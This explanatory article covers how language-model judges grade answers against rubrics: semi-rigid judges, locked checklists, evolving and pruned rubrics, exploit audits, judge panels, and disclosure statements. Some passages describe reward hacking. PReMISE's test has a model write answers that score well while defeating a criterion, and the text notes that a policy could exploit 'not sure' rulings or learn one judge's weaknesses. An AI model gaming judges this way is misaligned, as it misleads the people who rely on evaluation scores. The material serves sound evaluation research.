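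If the judge keeps making exceptions for the same reason, that reason probably belongs in the rubric. For example, if it often lowers the scores of replies that don't mention calling an ambulance, that criterion needs more weight. Reviewers also need to see some answers whose scores the judge left unchanged, because the log contains only the exceptions the judge noticed.

Epstein tested part of this procedure in the wargame. The semi-rigid judges could adjust the rulebook's numbers only within limits, and they had to state their reasons and their confidence. No person reviewed the adjustments, but Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings.

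Epstein hasn't tried the method on ordinary grading, where the studies described earlier disagree about whether a judge's overall choice beats a formula. None of those studies limited how far the judge could depart from the formula.

### What if the rubric doesn't settle the winner?

Judges sometimes use discretion without anyone noticing. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics that list criteria but not how to trade them off. If the chest-pain rubric had no weights, for example, a judge that picked reply A or reply B would be adding its own rule.

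Six open models received the exact verdicts on five criteria for pairs of answers, so they had nothing to read or grade. The instructions allowed them to name a winner only by the Pareto comparison described earlier, not by inventing weights or counting criteria. With reasoning switched off, every model got all the clear cases right, but they also named winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, depending on the model.

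Some of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the answers' labels. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice, which was always the answer that won on more criteria. The models were following a rule that the instructions had expressly banned. On the chest-pain question, that rule would pick reply B.

Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 rulings, but they did much worse with real text. On pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open model did so in 25 of 29. Some of these judges may have graded the criteria differently from the raters and seen no conflict.

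Pan and colleagues recommend that a judge either decline to name a winner or declare the extra rule it used. They tested declared rules on people's own ratings, without a model judge. Setting partial limits on the weights settled another 2.5% of all comparisons, but the result disagreed with the rater's overall choice in 3.9% of these new cases. The disagreement rate was only 0.9% in cases where one answer was at least as good in every respect. The declared rule usually matched the rater's overall choice, but an evaluation should report the decisions that needed it separately from those that didn't.

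### Locking the rubric and checking the evidence

RULERS, a system that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, gives the judge less discretion than a semi-rigid procedure. It works in three stages:

- **Locking:** A model turns the human rubric into a detailed checklist. The system saves this version and uses it unchanged for every answer.
- **Evidence:** The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where it can.
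- **Calibration:** A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples combines the results. If an answer's combined score is higher than 70% of those examples, it gets the human score at the same point in the human ranking.

In the chest-pain example, the judge would have to cite the words "call an ambulance" to credit the first criterion. A program can confirm that those words appear in the reply, but not that the reply uses them as advice.

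The researchers measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
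| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without matching to the spread of human scores | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

Calibration alone produced about a third of the improvement on the first set of essays and just over half of it on descriptions of data. Some of the rest may come from learning how much weight human raters gave each quality, as in Cao and colleagues' study, rather than from better judging. The regression in RULERS can learn these weights because it combines several separate scores, while calibration alone adjusts a single overall score.

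Removing any one part lowered agreement on all four datasets, but the table can't show which part matters most. On the first set of essays, the drops were 0.02 to 0.05, while the standard errors of the reduced versions were 0.04 to 0.06. The last row also keeps the regression, so none of the versions removes calibration completely.

Across four datasets and four judges, RULERS beat four other scoring methods in 14 of 16 combinations, losing only on summaries with the two Llama judges. With 100 human-scored examples instead of 200, it also did worse on summaries than a calibrated overall score (0.339 against 0.374). Its agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the rubric.

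All four judges are old, so newer ones may gain less. A developer also needs new human scores for each task. Locking a vague or incomplete rubric preserves its flaws.

### Rubrics that change as new faults appear

A fixed rubric can't catch a fault that nobody foresaw. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore expand rubrics while a policy trains. For each question, a model compares eight pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones.

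In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks under the fixed rubric, though the researchers consider the first one better. But the first answer's claim is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. New criteria therefore need checking as much as old ones do, since one that rewarded this claim would reward a mistake.

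Training with the growing rubrics raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, to 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for the fixed human-written rubrics. Correcting for length reduced the gain to 2.4 points, from 28.0% to 30.4%. On hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Drawing new criteria from single answers instead of comparing answers in pairs gave a lower win rate, 48.1%.

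Changing a rubric makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. Suppose reviewers add a criterion to the chest-pain rubric, worth 5 points, for not recommending someone else's medicine. Reply A meets it, so its score rises from 8/15 (0.53) to 13/20 (0.65), although the reply is the same. Reply C doesn't meet it, so its score falls from 15/15 (1.00) to 15/20 (0.75). This matters less during training, because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt under the same criteria. In a benchmark, though, a score increase caused by a new rubric can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

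A developer can separate the two effects by saving the old system's answers and grading them again with the new rubric. Suppose the old system scored 0.53 on the old rubric and a new system scores 0.80 on the new one, an apparent gain of 0.27. If the old answers score 0.65 on the new rubric, then 0.12 of the gain came from the rubric and 0.15 from the system. Rezaei and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring progress on a separate set of questions whose rubrics never changed.

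### Which criteria are worth keeping?

Rubrics also need pruning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, drop criteria that judges can't apply consistently. Several judges apply each criterion to many answers, and the method estimates how reliably they agree:

reliability = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers)

At the strictest setting, a criterion stays only if its agreement score reaches 0.80. With 15 answers, it stays if all the judges agree on 13, which gives 14/17, or 0.82, but is dropped if they agree on only 12, which gives 0.76. The method needs at least three judges.

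Removing the criteria that were hard to judge raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on the legal answers from *JUDGMENTBENCH*. This may be consistent with Han and Kim's finding that rewriting disputed clauses didn't bring judges closer to people, because Han and Kim kept every clause. Agreement may have risen here simply because the remaining criteria are easier to judge, so the total score may not measure quality any better. On financial tasks that called for a recommendation, the method kept only 286 of 624 criteria.

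A further step is to keep only the criteria that best separate the systems. On those financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria reproduced the full ranking as closely as 131 random ones. This saves money, but it drops any criterion that every current system passes. If every system now tells the chest-pain patient's family to call an ambulance, the benchmark would lose that criterion and wouldn't detect a later system that didn't. Essential criteria should stay even when they don't affect the ranking.

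Weights need checking too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared the weights in human-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that it could score, criteria with higher weights tended to get lower ratings from the panel.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits reusable rubrics in four ways. It checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges apply them consistently, whether the criteria predict human preferences, and whether a deliberately bad answer can score well. For the last test, one model writes an answer meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer is an exploit.

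No method of making rubrics did best on every test. The table compares three existing methods with the researchers' own rubrics, before and after two kinds of repair.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful exploits | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
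| PReMISE, criteria chosen by preference | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, loopholes closed | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

Judges agreed least about Auto-Rubric's criteria, which were the hardest to exploit, and agreed well about Inverse CAI's, which failed more than half the time. A developer who chose a rubric by agreement alone might well pick one that is easy to exploit.

The two repairs fixed different problems. Choosing by preference drops criteria that separate good and bad answers but don't consistently favour the one people preferred, as a criterion about length might. This made the rubrics about as good as the existing methods, but not clearly better. Closing loopholes adds instructions such as a cap on the score or a list of things not to reward. The system accepts an edit only if exploits fall and agreement between judges doesn't drop too far. The exploit rates are rough, because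 people confirmed only 72.7% of the model-flagged cases they checked.

### Reasons, rotation and panels

Wargaming handbooks suggest several ways to control an umpire's discretion, and Epstein adapts these to model judges. One is to record the reasons for each ruling. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), by the American research organisation CNA, warns of the "hand wave", in which a game breaks its own rules because the umpires don't keep track of their assumptions. Rao and Callison-Burch's software already requires a reason for every verdict. They caution that a model may invent its reason after reaching its verdict, so reviewers should check the reason against the answer.

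The British Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) also recommends rotating adjudicators. Rotating model judges might stop a policy from learning one judge's weaknesses. In a benchmark, each judge should grade the same questions for every system, so that no system gets harsher judges than another. Epstein compared different judges but didn't test rotation.

In *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2023), Tom Mouat has participants estimate the odds separately, reveal their estimates together and take the median. This prevents one bad estimate from deciding the result. If three judges score an answer 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and a fourth judge's refusal to answer is counted as 0, the mean is 0.49 but the median is 0.63.

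A panel should take the median of its members' final results, not of the numbers behind them. On one action in Epstein's experiment, two judges both gave a 65% chance of success, one with a difficulty of 17 and a bonus of 9, the other with a difficulty of 11 and a bonus of 3. Taking separate medians for difficulty and bonus gave a different result on 307 of 378 rulings. The same could happen with semi-rigid judges, since one may reward a merit in its verdicts and another in its final adjustment.

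Panels don't always help. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on 80 chatbot conversations with model-written labels. Voting among several runs of Gemini 3 Flash raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and voting among runs of GPT-5.4-nano lowered its accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A mixed panel matched 57.1% of the labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, probably because one of its three members was right only 19.4% of the time. They tested each set-up only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

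Mouat also recommends recording how far the estimates spread. As described earlier, the spread didn't show which of Epstein's rulings were fragile, but a wide spread might still predict which rulings would change if the panel ruled again.

### Letting the judge answer "not sure"

Some of Mouat's voting methods let participants answer "not sure", and many such answers show that a result is divisive. Epstein's panel had the same option but never used it. A ruling counted as "not sure" if the judge's confidence was below 0.4, and the lowest reported confidence was 0.56. Epstein suggests testing whether judges would use the option informatively if they had to consider it.

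If a judge can answer "not sure", the evaluation's designers also have to decide how to score that answer. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can skip the criterion, give it no points, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Suppose the judge can't decide whether reply A uses plain language, which is worth 2 points. With no points, the reply scores 8/15, or 0.53. With half credit, it scores 9/15, or 0.60. If the software skips the criterion, it scores 8/13, or 0.62.

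Skipping a criterion is risky in training because a policy that would fail it could gain by being vague enough for the judge to answer "not sure".

### What should an evaluation disclose?

Epstein proposes that every evaluation with a model judge publish an "adjudication statement", which would cover:

- how the judge rules, how far it may depart from the rubric, and whether it may abstain
- the exact model, its settings and the software that runs it
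- the rubric and the order of its items
- how often different judges agree
- how much of the score depends on the judge
- how many rulings people checked, and how often they disagreed
- how many rulings each main conclusion depends on
- how often the judge changes its rulings on a second run

Most of this comes from records that an evaluation already keeps, but the last item requires a second run. Epstein's own statement is incomplete because the experiment didn't record the models' exact versions or settings.

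The share of a score that depends on the judge is especially useful to report because it shows how much a different judge could change the result. If programs determine 85% of a score and a judge determines 15%, a different judge can move the score by at most 15 points out of 100. That could still change the order of two systems with close scores. An evaluation with semi-rigid judges should also publish the limit on changes, how many changes raised the score and how many lowered it, and how many the reviewers upheld.

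### Does permission to override bring back inconsistency?

It brings some back. Epstein's results show how often the semi-rigid judges' adjustments changed the rulebook's outcome, and how often random variation alone would change it. The last two columns are calculated from the totals.

| Judge | Outcomes changed | Expected from noise | Failures turned into passes | Passes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
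| Opus 5 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.8% | 3.0% | 13 | 5 |

Most of Opus's changes are more than noise, so they probably reflect a consistent assessment of the actions, whether or not that assessment is right. More than half of Gemini's changes could be noise, and nine games are too few to show that the rest aren't. Giving Gemini this discretion might make its judgments somewhat less consistent without any benefit.

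The judges also used the same permission in opposite ways, with Opus mostly making the rulebook harsher and Gemini mostly making it more lenient. When Epstein ran Opus through different software, Opus again lowered the number of passes, though by less. Meckel's umpire had similar freedom in choosing a column of odds, so two umpires could have favored different columns while both stayed within the tables.

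Counting the changes in each direction would show when most of them go one way, as it would have in the Japanese navy's wargame before Midway. The count can't show whether that imbalance is a mistake, because the rulebook itself may be too harsh or too lenient, so reviewers have to decide from the individual cases.

A developer could also accept a change only if the judge makes it in at least two of three runs. If the judge makes a particular baseless change 5% of the time, and the runs are independent, that change would pass only 0.7% of the time. Like the majority votes described earlier, this would filter out random changes, but not a bias that the judge repeats on every run.
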